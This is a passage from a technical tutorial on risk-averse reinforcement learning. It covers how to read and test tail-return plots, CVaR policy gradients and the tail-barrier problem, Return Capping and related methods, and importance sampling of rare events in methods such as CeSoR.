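e^(−2N(β − α)²).

With 100 episodes, the formula gives an upper limit of 61% on the probability that the estimated 5th percentile will be above the true 10th, but the exact binomial probability is only 2.4%. With 1,000 episodes, the limit falls to 0.7%. The formula is convenient for proofs, but the binomial calculation is more useful for planning a test.

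Claiming that one policy is better at every percentile requires stronger evidence, because the confidence band must hold along the whole curve at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives such a 95% band by shifting the curve sideways by √(ln 40/(2N)) in each direction, which is 13.6 percentage points for 100 episodes and 4.3 for 1,000. Below the 13.6th or 4.3rd percentile respectively, the band has no lower edge, so even if two sampled curves never touch, the true curves could still cross in the far tail.

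Choosing between policies by their measured tails introduces another error. Suppose a developer saves 25 equally good versions of a short-path policy during training, tests each on 100 episodes and keeps the one with the best CVaR at α = 0.05. Its measured CVaR will be about 35 points too high on average, because the developer has selected the luckiest sample. Greenberg and colleagues also select their final policies by validation score, measured every ten training steps, but they report results from separate test episodes, which removes this bias.

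### Spread over episodes and spread over training runs

So far we have looked at a single fixed policy. If the developer trains again with a new random seed, the same algorithm may produce a different policy with a different curve. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures variation between episodes of one policy separately from variation between training runs. For each, it reports both the IQR and the CVaR, because the IQR leaves out the tails. The CVaR over episodes describes the worst episodes of one policy, and the CVaR over runs describes the least successful training runs. In the paper's experiments on simulated control tasks and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

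Mixing the two kinds of variation can hide a dangerous policy. Suppose eight of ten training runs in the maze learn the long path and two learn the short one, and the tester pools 1,000 episodes from each run. Only 3.1% of the pooled returns are below 2, so the pooled 5th percentile is 2, although it is −34.4 for each of the two short-path policies. Plotting one mean per run is also misleading. Eight of the means are 2 and two are about 3.6, so the dangerous policies appear as outliers above the box and look like the best of the ten. Plotting a separate curve for each run avoids both mistakes.

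In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to defend simulated computer networks. They ran training 25 times for each experimental setting and tested the final policies for 1,000 episodes, reporting consistency between runs separately from the tails at the 5% level. Their score counts the machines an attacker has compromised, so the bad tail is the upper one. The score includes machines that the attacker takes and the defender restores within a single time step. The usual reward misses these machines, so a plot of returns would not show them.

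Few studies can include that many runs. If an algorithm fails in one training run out of five, a study with six runs has a 26% chance of containing no failures, compared with 0.4% for a study with 25. Extra test episodes do not make up for missing runs. For instance, the shaded bands around the training curves of Greenberg and colleagues come from resampling episodes, so they show how precisely the tests measured the trained policies, but not how a new training run would turn out.

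Training runs often produce distinctly different policies, and their average score may then describe none of them. Mead and colleagues ran CVaR-PPO, a tail-trained baseline, six times in the continuous version of the maze. Two runs learned the guard-avoiding path, one learned the short path and three never reached the goal. At α = 0.05, a successful policy scores a few points below zero, a short-path policy about −54, and a policy that avoids the guard but wanders until the time limit about −160. Six such runs would average about −90, which is not close to any run's score. All six runs of Mead and colleagues' own method, which trains on every episode but caps the high returns, found the guard-avoiding path.

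In another test by Mead and colleagues, a car has to find its way through a network of roads with uncertain travel times. They did eight training runs, and in two of the runs with the baseline, CVaR-PPO, the agent never learned to reach the destination. They left these two out of the main plot to give what they call "a more representative baseline". They disclose this in the text and show the full plot in an appendix, where the baseline's average is substantially worse.

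The omission makes the baseline look better, so it gives no reason to suspect Mead and colleagues of favouring their own method. Still, in a paper about avoiding bad outcomes, failure in a quarter of the baseline's runs is an important result, and a reader who looks only at the main plot will miss it. Mead and colleagues take the failures as a sign that their method may be more robust. The road test is weak evidence for this, because if both methods were equally likely to fail, the two failures in sixteen runs would both fall on the baseline 23% of the time. The maze is better evidence, because if both methods were equally likely to succeed, all six runs of their method would be among the eight successes in twelve runs only 3% of the time.

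Some standard summaries drop failed runs automatically. The interquartile mean, for example, averages only the middle half of the runs. With eight runs, it discards the two lowest and the two highest, so it would have removed the same two failures.

### Ranking policies by a lower confidence bound

Some researchers would rather compare policies by a single number that takes account of spread. Flageat, Lim and Cully, in *Beyond Expected Return*, propose the lower confidence bound:

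LCB = mean return − w × spread.

The user chooses the weight w, and setting w = 0 gives the ordinary mean. (The paper calls this weight α, but it is unrelated to the tail level.) The paper measures spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the returns from their median, so half of the returns lie within one MAD of the median.

The motivating example for the proposal is a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast on 85% of days and burns the eggs on the rest. A second robot cooks a plainer breakfast every day and has the same mean return. Most people would prefer the second robot, but the mean does not distinguish them. The MAD is little better. If the excellent breakfasts are all about equally good, more than half of the first robot's returns lie close to the median, so its MAD is near zero however badly the eggs burn on the other days.

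In the maze, the metric fails because it ranks the short path above the long path however large w is. The short path's median is 10 and 80% of its returns are exactly 10, so its MAD is 0 and its LCB is 3.6 for every w. The long path scores 2. Replacing the MAD with the IQR doesn't help, because the short path's IQR is also 0. With the standard deviation as the measure of spread, the long path would rank higher for any w above 0.083.

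Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because it resists outliers, which can distort the standard deviation when there are few test episodes. This makes sense if the outliers are flukes that a user can ignore, but in a test meant to find rare disasters, the user most needs to know about the outliers.

Their experiments show that the metric can change a ranking. They trained simulated robots with several algorithms, ten times each, and tested every policy for 256 episodes. On a four-legged robot with a randomly varied starting state, a widely used algorithm called soft actor-critic had a mean return of 7,269, against 5,306 for evolution strategies, which randomly changes the policy's parameters. At w = 2,000 the order reversed, with soft actor-critic scoring 3,646 and evolution strategies 4,627. Their MADs were only 1.70 and 0.31, so evolution strategies scores higher only if w exceeds roughly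 1,400, which means a user would give up about 1,400 points of mean return to reduce the typical deviation by one point. Few people worried about disasters would make that trade, since a deviation of 1.70 on a return of 7,269 is harmless.

The metric's name can also mislead. The metric comes from Bayesian optimisation, where the spread measures uncertainty about an unknown value and shrinks as data come in. Here the spread measures how much the returns vary, which more testing does not reduce. Returns can also fall below the resulting value.

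The LCB suits users who value repeatability for its own sake, such as someone who shares a kitchen with a robot and wants to anticipate how it will move. To assess the risk of rare disasters, the tester can average the worst 13 of the same 256 episodes, which gives a rough estimate of CVaR at α = 0.05.

### A checklist for plots of returns

- Give the number of test episodes for each policy and the number of training runs, and say whether the episodes are separate from those used to choose the policy.
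- Say whether high values are good or bad, and name any harm that the score does not count.
- On a box plot, state the whisker rule and keep the outlying points. If there are too many to draw, give their number and the worst value.
- On a percentile plot, draw the full curve and an enlarged left end, and mark α, the mean and the CVaR.
- Put confidence intervals on the low percentiles, and do not interpret the curve where it rests on only a handful of episodes.
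- Give each training run its own curve, including the failures. If a run is missing, say so on the plot or in its caption.
- Put the policies through the same random events where the simulator allows it.
- Test the policy in the form in which people will use it. The agents of Greenberg and colleagues choose actions at random from the policy's probabilities during training but always take the most probable action in tests, so a curve drawn from training episodes would describe a different policy.

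## Training on the worst episodes

An ordinary policy gradient method uses every episode in a batch, weighting each by how far its return lies above or below a baseline. Maximising the CVaR requires a gradient that depends only on the lower tail of returns. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) derived the gradient that most later methods start from.

### The gradient of the tail average

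A short derivation begins with the formula CVaR_α(G) = max over y of { y − E[(y − G)⁺]/α }. The best y is the VaR, and at a maximum a very small change in y makes no difference to the expression in braces. Changing the policy slightly also moves the VaR, but for the same reason we can ignore this movement and hold y at its present value v. That leaves the mean of −(v − G)⁺/α, which is an ordinary average over episodes, so the ordinary policy gradient applies:

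∇θ CVaR_α = E[ (G − v) Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) | G ≤ v ].

Tamar and colleagues reach the same formula by differentiating the tail average directly, using the fact that the tail always holds a fraction α of the episodes. The estimate from N episodes is

(1/(αN)) Σᵢ 1[Rᵢ ≤ v̂] (Rᵢ − v̂) Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ),

where v̂ is the α-quantile of the batch and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With N = 400 and α = 0.05, one update goes as follows:

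1. Run the current policy for 400 episodes and record the returns.
2. Sort the returns and take the 20th smallest as v̂.
3. Give each of the 20 worst episodes the weight Rᵢ − v̂, and the other 380 a weight of zero.
4. Shift the policy so that the actions in the 20 worst episodes become less likely, in proportion to each episode's shortfall.

The 20th episode also has a weight of zero, because its return is v̂, so only 19 episodes affect the update, all with negative weights. The update makes the agent less likely to repeat what it did in its worst episodes. Other actions become more likely only because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

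In the simplified maze, this works well. If the agent takes the short path half the time, the VaR is −12.2 and the worst 5% of episodes are all short-path episodes in which the guard charged more than 22.2. The update therefore makes the short path less likely. Once the probability p of taking the short path falls below 32%, the VaR is 2 and the CVaR is 2 − 99.7p. Lowering p by one percentage point then raises the CVaR by about one point, so training pushes p towards zero.

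The baseline matters more here than in an ordinary policy gradient, where any constant baseline gives the correct gradient on average. Tamar and colleagues warn against applying the ordinary gradient to the worst episodes without subtracting v̂, and give an example in which the error can be arbitrarily large. In the maze, adding 1,000 to every return would not change which path is better, but without the baseline it would give nearly all of the 20 worst episodes large positive weights, and the update would send the agent towards the guard.

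Because v̂ is an estimate, the gradient is slightly biased, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues prove that training still converges to a local optimum of the CVaR if the step size shrinks suitably and the batch size slowly grows. The proof assumes that returns have a continuous distribution, so no single value occurs in a sizeable share of episodes.

They tried the method on the video game Tetris, with α = 0.05 and batches of 1,000 games. Their controller had a lower average score than one trained by ordinary policy gradient, but did better in its worst 5% of games. The largest difference was that the tail-trained controller was less likely to create deep wells, which are columns of empty cells between filled neighbours. Filling a well can clear several lines at once, but the pile grows higher in the meantime.

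### Successes that have no effect on training

Using 20 episodes out of 400 makes the estimate noisy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calls αN the effective sample size of the CVaR gradient, and αN can be tiny in small batches. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, updated the policy after every 20 episodes and used α = 0.1 in their maze. Under the sorting rule above, one episode per batch would have a nonzero weight.

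Larger batches reduce the noise but don't help with what Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. An episode can go well because the guard was away or because the agent chose well. The CVaR gradient gives the episode zero weight either way, so the agent cannot learn from its good choices.

Suppose an agent early in training wanders the maze until time runs out in 90% of episodes, takes the short path in 5% and takes the long path in 5%. An episode of wandering returns −32, as in the published maze. A batch of 400 contains about 20 long-path episodes, which show the behaviour the agent should learn. But v̂, the 20th-smallest return, is −32. The long-path episodes have zero weight because their returns are above v̂, and the 360 failures have zero weight because their returns equal it. Only episodes in which the agent took the short path and paid the guard more than 42 have any weight,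 and there is about one per batch. The agent therefore learns to avoid the short path but learns nothing about reaching the goal.

Once the agent stops taking the short path, even that one episode disappears. Greenberg and colleagues say a policy has a β-tail barrier if all its return quantiles up to β are equal. When β is larger than α, every episode normally falls either above v̂ or exactly on it, so every weight is zero and the policy stops changing. In the published maze, they found a barrier as wide as 0.9, because up to 90% of episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard. In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tracked the size of the gradient during one run in a similar maze and found it was zero most of the time.

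A lucky batch could still free the agent, but Greenberg and colleagues prove that this is very unlikely. If the policy has a β-tail barrier, the probability that training gets past it within n updates is at most

n e^(−2N(β − α)²).

In their example, N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25. On average 100 of the 400 returns lie at the barrier, and v̂ can rise above it only if fewer than 20 do. The probability of this is at most e^(−32), by the limit given earlier for errors in a sampled quantile. Otherwise the gradient is zero and the policy stays the same, so the same limit applies to the next batch. Over a million updates, the probability of an escape is still below 10⁻⁷.

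Tamar and colleagues had noticed that their proof does not cover tied returns. They suggested adding an arbitrarily small random amount to each return, but considered the issue of little practical importance because they had seen no trouble with Tetris, where scores are whole numbers. The noise does restore a gradient, but the weights of tied episodes are then no larger than the noise, so negligible noise gives a negligible gradient. Tamar and colleagues had also first trained the Tetris controller for several iterations by ordinary policy gradient, which makes a tie among many of the lowest returns less likely.

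Blindness to success can also lead an agent into a barrier that it did not face at the start of training. In Mead and colleagues' betting game, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with a 0.8 probability of winning. It can stake any multiple of one-eighth of its tokens, from none to all. Staking everything every time gives the highest mean gain, 252 tokens, but loses all 16 in 74% of games. Never betting gives a return of 0. The policy with the best CVaR at α = 0.2 gains at least 16 tokens in at least 80% of games. It has to adapt its stakes to its winnings, since staking one-eighth every time gives a CVaR of only about 1.2.

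The agent trained on the plain CVaR gradient ended up betting almost nothing. The worst fifth of games were mostly ones in which it lost bets, so the updates made betting less likely, and the games it won had no weight to offset this. An agent that never bets always gets a return of 0, so it has reached a tail barrier, where the gradient is zero.

Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, CeSoR, deals with the barrier by starting at α = 1 and gradually lowering α to its target. The agent first learns to reach the goal and then to avoid the guard. Mead and colleagues object that an agent trained this way may get stuck on the risk-neutral policy if the cautious policy is very different. The other fixes try to use the good episodes from the start without changing the objective.

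### Capping the good returns

In Return Capping, Mead and colleagues keep every episode but count any return above a cap C as C. The agent maximises the mean capped return, E[min(G, C)]. They prove that this gives a policy with the best CVaR if C equals the VaR of such a policy.

The proof writes the mean capped return as an average over quantiles,

E[min(G, C)] = ∫₀¹ min(VaR_u(G), C) du,

and splits the integral at α. Below α, capping can only lower the quantiles, so this part is at most α times the policy's CVaR, and therefore at most α times the best CVaR. Above α, no capped quantile exceeds C, so this part is at most (1 − α)C. The policy π* reaches both limits, because its quantiles up to α are no higher than C and the rest are no lower. It therefore has the highest possible mean capped return. Any policy that equals it must also reach the limit below α, so its CVaR is the best possible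 too.

In the simplified maze at α = 0.05, π* takes the long path and its VaR is 2. Capping returns at C = 2 gives a mean of about −3.0 on the short path and 2 on the long one, compared with 3.6 and 2 without the cap. The cap removes the short path's 8-point advantage when the guard is away but doesn't change its losses.

The cap also gives the beginner's successes some weight. In the batch of 400, the average capped return is about −29. Each of the 20 long-path episodes lies 31 points above that average, and short-path episodes lie about 26 points above it, so an ordinary policy gradient at first makes both ways of reaching the goal more common. As wandering becomes rarer, the 5-point difference between them starts to matter.

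To show which actions deserve credit, Mead and colleagues also spread the capped return over the steps of the episode. If Rₜ is the total reward up to step t, the adjusted reward is

min(Rₜ, C) − min(Rₜ₋₁, C).

For example, an agent that takes the short path without meeting the guard has a total of −6 before it receives the 16 for the goal. With C = 2, it receives only 8 for the goal, which brings the total to 2. If the agent has paid the guard 30, it receives the full 16, because the total is still below the cap. The reward for the same action depends on the rewards so far, so Mead and colleagues include the running total in the agent's state. Luo and Delage point out that the adjusted rewards add up to the capped return only if the agent does not discount them. Mead and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 for their experiments, so the sum is only approximate there.

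A developer does not know the VaR of π* in advance, so Return Capping estimates the current policy's VaR from each batch and moves the cap part of the way towards it, but never below a fixed minimum. Without this minimum, the cap could follow the beginner's VaR down to −32. Wandering and the long path would then have the same capped return, and the agent would again gain nothing by reaching the goal. The CVaR of any policy is a safe minimum, because it cannot exceed the best CVaR, which cannot exceed the VaR of π*. Mead and colleagues suggest a value slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. In the simplified maze, any cap between −32 and about 8 makes the long path the best option.

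Mead and colleagues compared Return Capping with the plain CVaR gradient and with CVaR-PPO. CVaR-PPO trains only on the worst episodes, using PPO, a common policy gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. All methods had the same number of environment steps. The plain CVaR gradient and CVaR-PPO could use those steps either for small batches or for fewer updates, and the researchers reported whichever worked better.

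Return Capping did best in the betting game with each of the three minimum caps tested. In the continuous maze, all six Return Capping runs found the safe path, compared with two of the six CVaR-PPO runs, and no run with the plain gradient reached the goal. That version of the maze is harder than the original because every step subtracts a point, however long the episode. Wandering therefore scores worse in the tail than the short path, so training gets stuck on the short path more easily. In the grid version, with α = 0.2, CVaR-PPO also found the safe path consistently, but Return Capping needed only about half as many steps.

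In Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires engines to set a spacecraft down gently, Mead and colleagues added a bonus for landing on the right-hand side, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 70 and standard deviation 100. The bonus raises the mean return by 70, but its own CVaR is about −70 at α = 0.2, so a cautious agent should land on the left. Agents trained with the plain gradient never learned to land. Those trained with CVaR-PPO and Return Capping both landed on the left, but the CVaR-PPO agents remained overcautious and scored lower. A minimum cap based on a simple conservative policy did not work reliably, so Mead and colleagues had to use the CVaR of a risk-neutral agent, which took an extra 400,000 steps to train.

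### Mixing, predicting and adding quantiles

Luo and colleagues start from the observation that a cautious agent often needs to be cautious in only a few states. On an empty road, for instance, a careful driver and a hurried one may do the same things. They build the policy as a mixture,

π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s),

where πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy and the CVaR gradient trains both π′ and the weight w(s), which lies between 0 and 1. An offline method, which learns from stored data, can train πⁿ on all the episodes collected so far. Because πⁿ already reaches the goal, most episodes no longer end in the same low return and the tail barrier disappears.

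They tested this in a grid maze, supplying the optimal risk-neutral policy in advance. After training, w was high only near the start, where the two paths separate, and the agent followed the risk-neutral policy after that. The mixture also did well in Lunar Lander and in two simulations of walking robots where the plain gradient left the robot near its starting point. Luo and Delage later dropped the two robot tests because a policy can earn high returns in them by wandering around the starting point, which makes it hard to say what cautious behaviour would be.

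The mixture depends on the two policies agreeing in most states. In Luo and colleagues' Lunar Lander task, the random bonus on the right has a mean of zero, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either side. When Mead and colleagues tested the mixture with their mean bonus of 70, πⁿ steered towards the right and the mixture became risk-neutral.

Kim and Min multiply each reward by the predicted probability that the episode will end in the tail. Luo and Delage write the adjusted reward as f(s, k) r, where f is a learned predictor, s is the state and k is the total reward so far. If the agent has already paid the guard 100, the episode will almost certainly end in the tail and its rewards count almost in full, but if the agent has passed the guard's zone without paying, they count for almost nothing. Every episode contributes to the update, but the predictor has to adjust as the policy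 changes throughout training. In Luo and Delage's tests, this method made some early progress in the maze and then failed, and it learned no reasonable policy in Lunar Lander. They suspect that the predictor is hard to learn from running totals.

Their own method adds a second gradient to the CVaR gradient. The CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α, so they can write the objective as

(1 − ω) CVaR_α(G) + ω E[VaR_β(G)], with β drawn uniformly from 0 to α.

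The two terms are equal for every policy, so the weight ω does not affect which policy is best, only how the agent estimates the gradient. For the second term, the agent uses a step-by-step equation for quantiles to learn a value function that gives the quantiles of the remaining return.

The agent draws a level β at the start of each episode, then adjusts it at every step according to whether the rewards so far have been better or worse than the value function predicted. In the simplest form of the method, an action gets a credit of β if the outcome is at least as good as the predicted quantile and β − 1 if it is worse. At β = 0.05, the credit is +0.05 or −0.95. Good episodes now affect training, although bad outcomes still count for far more.

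### Why the comparisons disagree

Luo and Delage tested five of these methods, with ten training runs each, in a grid maze, in Lunar Lander with a zero-mean bonus, and on an inverted pendulum. In the pendulum task, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. If the cart is to the right of a certain point, each reward also includes zero-mean noise, so a cautious agent should stay to the left.

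Their method found the safe path quickly in the maze and earned high returns while acting cautiously in the other two tasks. Return Capping also earned high returns, but some of its maze runs took the risky path, and it did not consistently avoid the noisy region in the pendulum task. The plain gradient failed in the maze, but in the pendulum task it learned to avoid the noisy region, though slowly. This fits the tail-barrier explanation, because failures in the pendulum task do not all have the same return. A pole that falls after 12 steps scores less than one that falls after 40.

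The two sets of maze results for Return Capping seem to conflict, but the experiments differed in several ways that could explain it.

| | Mead and colleagues | Luo and Delage |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | moves with the estimated VaR, above a low minimum | fixed at 0 |
| Data per update | 10,000 steps (continuous maze) or 1,000 steps (grid) | 20 episodes |
| Input to the policy | position and total reward so far | position |
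| Training method | PPO, with six passes over each batch | plain policy gradient |
| α | 0.05 (continuous) or 0.2 (grid) | 0.1 |

The cap is probably the most important difference. Luo and Delage fixed it at the value the equivalence proof requires, the VaR of the best policy. Mead and colleagues had already found that this works badly in mazes. In their continuous maze, they tried minimum caps of −3.7 (the VaR of the best policy), −54 and −151, and the final policy depended heavily on the choice. With a high cap, the agent tended to learn the short path and never discovered the long one. With a low cap, all routes to the goal with returns above the cap initially score the same, so the agent has time to explore. In the betting game, however, the highest minimum cap gave the best results.

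The proof shows that π* has the highest mean capped return, but not that an agent improving its policy in small steps will find π*. The 2026 results are therefore evidence against fixing the cap at its theoretical value in a maze, but they provide little evidence about a cap that starts low and moves. This is still a drawback for a developer with a new task, because nobody has a rule for telling in advance whether the task is more like the maze or the betting game.

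Each of these papers also reports the best results for its own method. Jeong and Hong (2026), in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, are no exception, but they also compared four older methods in which they had no stake. The agent must decide on which of ten dates, if any, to exercise a financial option that pays the amount by which the highest of 20 to 200 asset prices exceeds 100. Jeong and Hong trained every method ten times at α = 0.2 in each of 12 settings with equally volatile assets.

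The plain CVaR gradient collapsed in 13 of its 120 runs, meaning that the agent learned to exercise almost immediately, and the mixture collapsed in 16. For a given starting price, exercising on the first date always pays the same amount, either 0 or 10. A policy that always does so has the widest possible tail barrier, so the CVaR gradient cannot change it. Return Capping and the quantile method of Luo and Delage had no collapsed runs, and the quantile method scored between 0.4% and 3% higher than Return Capping in all 12 settings. The plain gradient also scored higher than Return Capping in the four settings where none of its runs collapsed.

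Return Capping also benefited from information that a developer would not normally have. Jeong and Hong calculated its minimum cap from the results of agents already trained with their own method, and they did not count that training in the reported times.

Their own method relies on the fact that exercising an option does not affect asset prices. After each episode, the agent can work out what it would have received on every other date, so it can learn from good choices it did not make. A driving agent could not do this, because other drivers would have reacted differently if it had braked. The method also starts training at α = 1 and gradually lowers α. It had the best average CVaR in all 12 settings, and in 12 more with unequal volatilities, though its lead over the quantile method was sometimes as small as 0.003 on a score of 89.

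None of these methods has a proof that training reaches the best CVaR. Tamar and colleagues' result covers only local optima and continuous returns. Mead and colleagues prove a result for Return Capping at the right cap, but they don't prove that the moving cap reaches it. Luo and Delage leave open whether their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. In Lunar Lander and the pendulum task, they reduce ω to zero during training, so the last stage uses the plain CVaR gradient and has the same guarantee as that method. Jeong and Hong prove that the gradient becomes small for a fixed α under several technical conditions, but the gradient is also small at a tail barrier.

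A developer can check for the barrier during training by counting how many of the worst αN returns in each batch are equal. If nearly all of them are, the CVaR gradient is close to zero, whether the agent has learned the task or is stuck. To help tell which is the case, the developer can temporarily raise α until these returns differ, or compare the shared return with that of a policy that does nothing.

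## Getting enough rare events into training

An agent trained on the lower tail of returns can only learn from bad episodes that appear in its training batches. When the worst events are too rare to appear there, the trainer can make the conditions that lead to them more common and correct for the change, or leave the conditions alone and estimate the worst episodes from moderately bad ones.

### Sampling danger more often

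Consider again the trapdoor that opens in one episode out of a thousand and subtracts 10,000 from the short path's usual return of 10. In a simulator, the trainer could open it in half of the episodes. Each episode then needs an importance weight, which is the real probability of its conditions divided by their probability in training. An episode with the trapdoor open has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and one with it shut has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The weighted returns are

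0.002 × (−9,990) = −19.98 and 1.998 × 10 = 19.98.

The two weighted returns occur equally often, so their mean is 0, which is the short path's true mean return. The weights would give the right mean for any training probability between 0 and 1, but the probability affects how noisy the estimate is. With 400 episodes, opening the trapdoor half the time cuts the standard error from 15.8 to 1.0. An agent that compares the estimate with the long path's return of 2 correctly picks the long path in about 98% of batches, compared with 33% when the trapdoor opens at its natural rate.

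The same correction can make an estimate unreliable if training makes some ordinary condition too rare. Suppose the trainer puts the guard in 99% of episodes instead of 20%. A batch of 400 then contains about four episodes without a guard, each with a weight of 0.8/0.01 = 80, while each guard episode has a weight of about 0.2. One more or one fewer guard-free episode changes the estimated mean return by 2, which is more than the 1.6 difference between the two paths. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 6 for this batch.

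Weights also multiply when an episode contains many random events. The car ahead in Greenberg and colleagues' driving task makes 20 random decisions, and a factor of 1.4 for each would give the episode a weight of more than 800. Weights for continuous quantities may have no upper limit. If the trainer halved the guard's mean payment to 16, a payment of x would have the weight ½e^(x/32), and the variance of the weights would be infinite. An automatic sampler could drift to this setting by accident after a few unlucky batches.

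In *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2019) criticise earlier importance-sampling methods, by Frank and colleagues (2008) and by Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), for relying on the trainer to know which conditions to change. Their own method chooses the conditions automatically. Before each policy update, a statistical model predicts which distribution of conditions will lead to the best next policy. The agent trains on a batch from that distribution, and the new policy's score becomes another data point for the model. The policy network has too many parameters to use as input to this model, so the model uses a "fingerprint", a short summary of the states the policy visits or the actions it takes.

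The fingerprint method scores a policy by running it under every possible condition and weighting the results by their real probabilities, instead of using importance weights. For the trapdoor, this takes only two episodes: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−9,990) = 0. This is practical only when a few variables describe the conditions, and the method still optimises the mean return.

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) also optimises the mean, but it keeps the weights. Its agent decides where to place backups of computing services in case a server fails. The simulator produces failures in proportion to their contribution to expected costs, and the weights correct for the changed failure rate. The trained policy then runs where failures happen at their natural rate.

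### A sampler that learns which conditions are hard

Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR, applies importance sampling to the tail. They prove that if a trainer could sample only from the worst fraction α of episodes, every importance weight would equal α and the variance of the CVaR gradient would fall to at most α times its usual value. This would make up for the data that tail training normally discards. But the trainer doesn't know in advance which conditions produce those episodes, and those conditions change as the agent learns.

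CeSoR therefore trains a sampler alongside the agent. The sampler is a probability distribution over the environment's conditions with a few adjustable parameters. In the maze there are two, the guard's probability and the mean payment, which start at their real values of 0.2 and 32. With the default settings, each batch of 400 episodes goes as follows:

1. Draw the conditions for 80 reference episodes from the real distribution, and for the other 320 from the sampler.
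2. Give each reference episode a weight of 1. Give each of the others its importance weight, but raise any weight below 1/5 to 1/5 and cut any weight above 5 to 5.
3. Run the policy in all 400 episodes without showing the agent the conditions.
4. Find the α-quantile of the reference returns and the 20% quantile of the sampler's returns, and take the higher of the two as a cutoff. Refit the sampler to the conditions of the episodes at or below the cutoff, using the weights.
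5. Update the policy with the weighted tail gradient, at a tail level that starts at 1 and falls in a straight line to α over the first 80% of training.

Step 4 is a version of the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for simulating rare events. The sampler approaches the worst 5% in stages. It moves towards the worst fifth of its own episodes, then towards the worst fifth of the new ones, and stops when enough of them lie in the real tail. Because of the 20% rule, each refit uses at least 64 episodes.

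If the agent always takes the short path in the simplified maze, the tail at α = 0.05 consists of guard episodes with payments above 44.4, which average 76.4. The sampler therefore moves towards a guard probability near 1 and a mean payment of 76.4. An exponential distribution with that mean still produces many small payments, so only about 56% of the sampler's episodes fall in the tail, which is 11 times the natural rate.

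The reference episodes keep exposing the agent and the sampler to ordinary conditions, which matters when a different condition becomes dangerous. They also provide the quantile estimate in step 5, but this estimate is poor at small α. At α = 0.01, a set of 80 reference episodes has a 45% chance of containing no return below the true quantile.

### The three test problems

The sampler and the falling tail level solve different problems, and in the published maze only the agent trained with both learned the long path. Greenberg and colleagues trained one version with the sampler but a fixed tail level of 0.05. It failed through blindness to success, as the plain tail gradient did. The plain tail gradient's agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes ranked among the worst 5%. A second version, with the falling tail level but no sampler, learned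 the short path. Starting the plain tail gradient from a risk-neutral policy did not help either, because that policy already favoured the short path.

The second failure needs explaining because the objective switches from favouring the short path to favouring the long one early in training. In the simplified maze, the long path has the better CVaR at any tail level below 0.8, and the schedule passes 0.8 at about batch 42 of 250. By then, an agent that has learned to reach the goal by the short path may rarely try the long one.

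Greenberg and colleagues credit the sampler with keeping the agent cautious during this phase. Exact weights would prevent that, because on average they cancel the extra danger, but the clipped weights do not. In the earlier example with a guard in 99% of sampled episodes, a guard-free episode would have a weight of 5 instead of 80. With the reference episodes included, guard episodes would then hold half of the batch's total weight instead of a fifth. Clipping therefore biases training towards caution in this example, and it could be enough on its own to make the agent take the long path, since a risk-neutral agent gives up the short path once the guard's probability exceeds 25%.

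Once the agent had learned to avoid the guard, the guard's settings no longer affected the agent's returns, and the sampler gradually went back to the real distribution.

In the driving game, the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds. It must stay close behind without leaving its lane or colliding, and it sees the other car's position and speed with a delay of 0.7 seconds. Greenberg and colleagues set α to 0.01, so the plain tail gradient used four episodes per batch. The agent trained this way had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral one. CeSoR's agent had a CVaR cost 28% lower than the baselines'. It kept a safer distance and used the accelerator and brake less often. During training, the sampler made the car ahead turn and make emergency stops more often, and the mean return of the sampled episodes came close to the CVaR under real conditions.

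The third task is to rent servers for a website whose traffic occasionally surges. The risk-neutral agent normally ran four servers and was slow to serve users when a surge came. The agent trained with the plain tail gradient paid for eight servers at all times. CeSoR's agent ran five and added more when traffic rose. This gave it a better CVaR than the plain tail gradient did and reduced the mean return less.

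The server task was also the hardest for the sampler. Ideally, most training episodes would have contained exactly one surge, but the sampler could only change the surges' overall frequency, which also produces episodes with none or several. When Greenberg and colleagues refitted it to the worst 30% of episodes instead of the worst 20%, the sampler failed altogether. A trainer can detect this failure by comparing mean returns, which should be lower in the sampler's episodes than in the reference episodes if the sampler has found the hard conditions.

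These results come from one trained agent per method in each task, so they are good evidence that the method can work, but not that it works reliably.

### What the trainer must control

CeSoR works only if the trainer controls part of the environment's randomness, which is usually easy in a simulator. Greenberg and colleagues point out that it can also be possible in the real world, where someone collecting driving data can choose the hours and the roads. But they cannot make other drivers brake hard, and a hospital training an agent on old patient records cannot generate more of the rare cases.

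The trainer also has to choose which conditions the sampler may change. If the sampler controls the weather but pedestrians cause the accidents, its episodes will be no more dangerous than ordinary ones.

Even with the right controls, the sampler needs episodes that indicate how to adjust. The guard's payments vary in size, so moderately bad episodes indicate which adjustments make worse ones more likely. The trapdoor is either open or shut, so it provides no intermediate episodes to learn from. If it opens once in a million episodes, a sampler that starts from the real probability will probably never draw an episode in which it opens, and so won't learn to make it more common. The trainer would have to raise the probability by hand.

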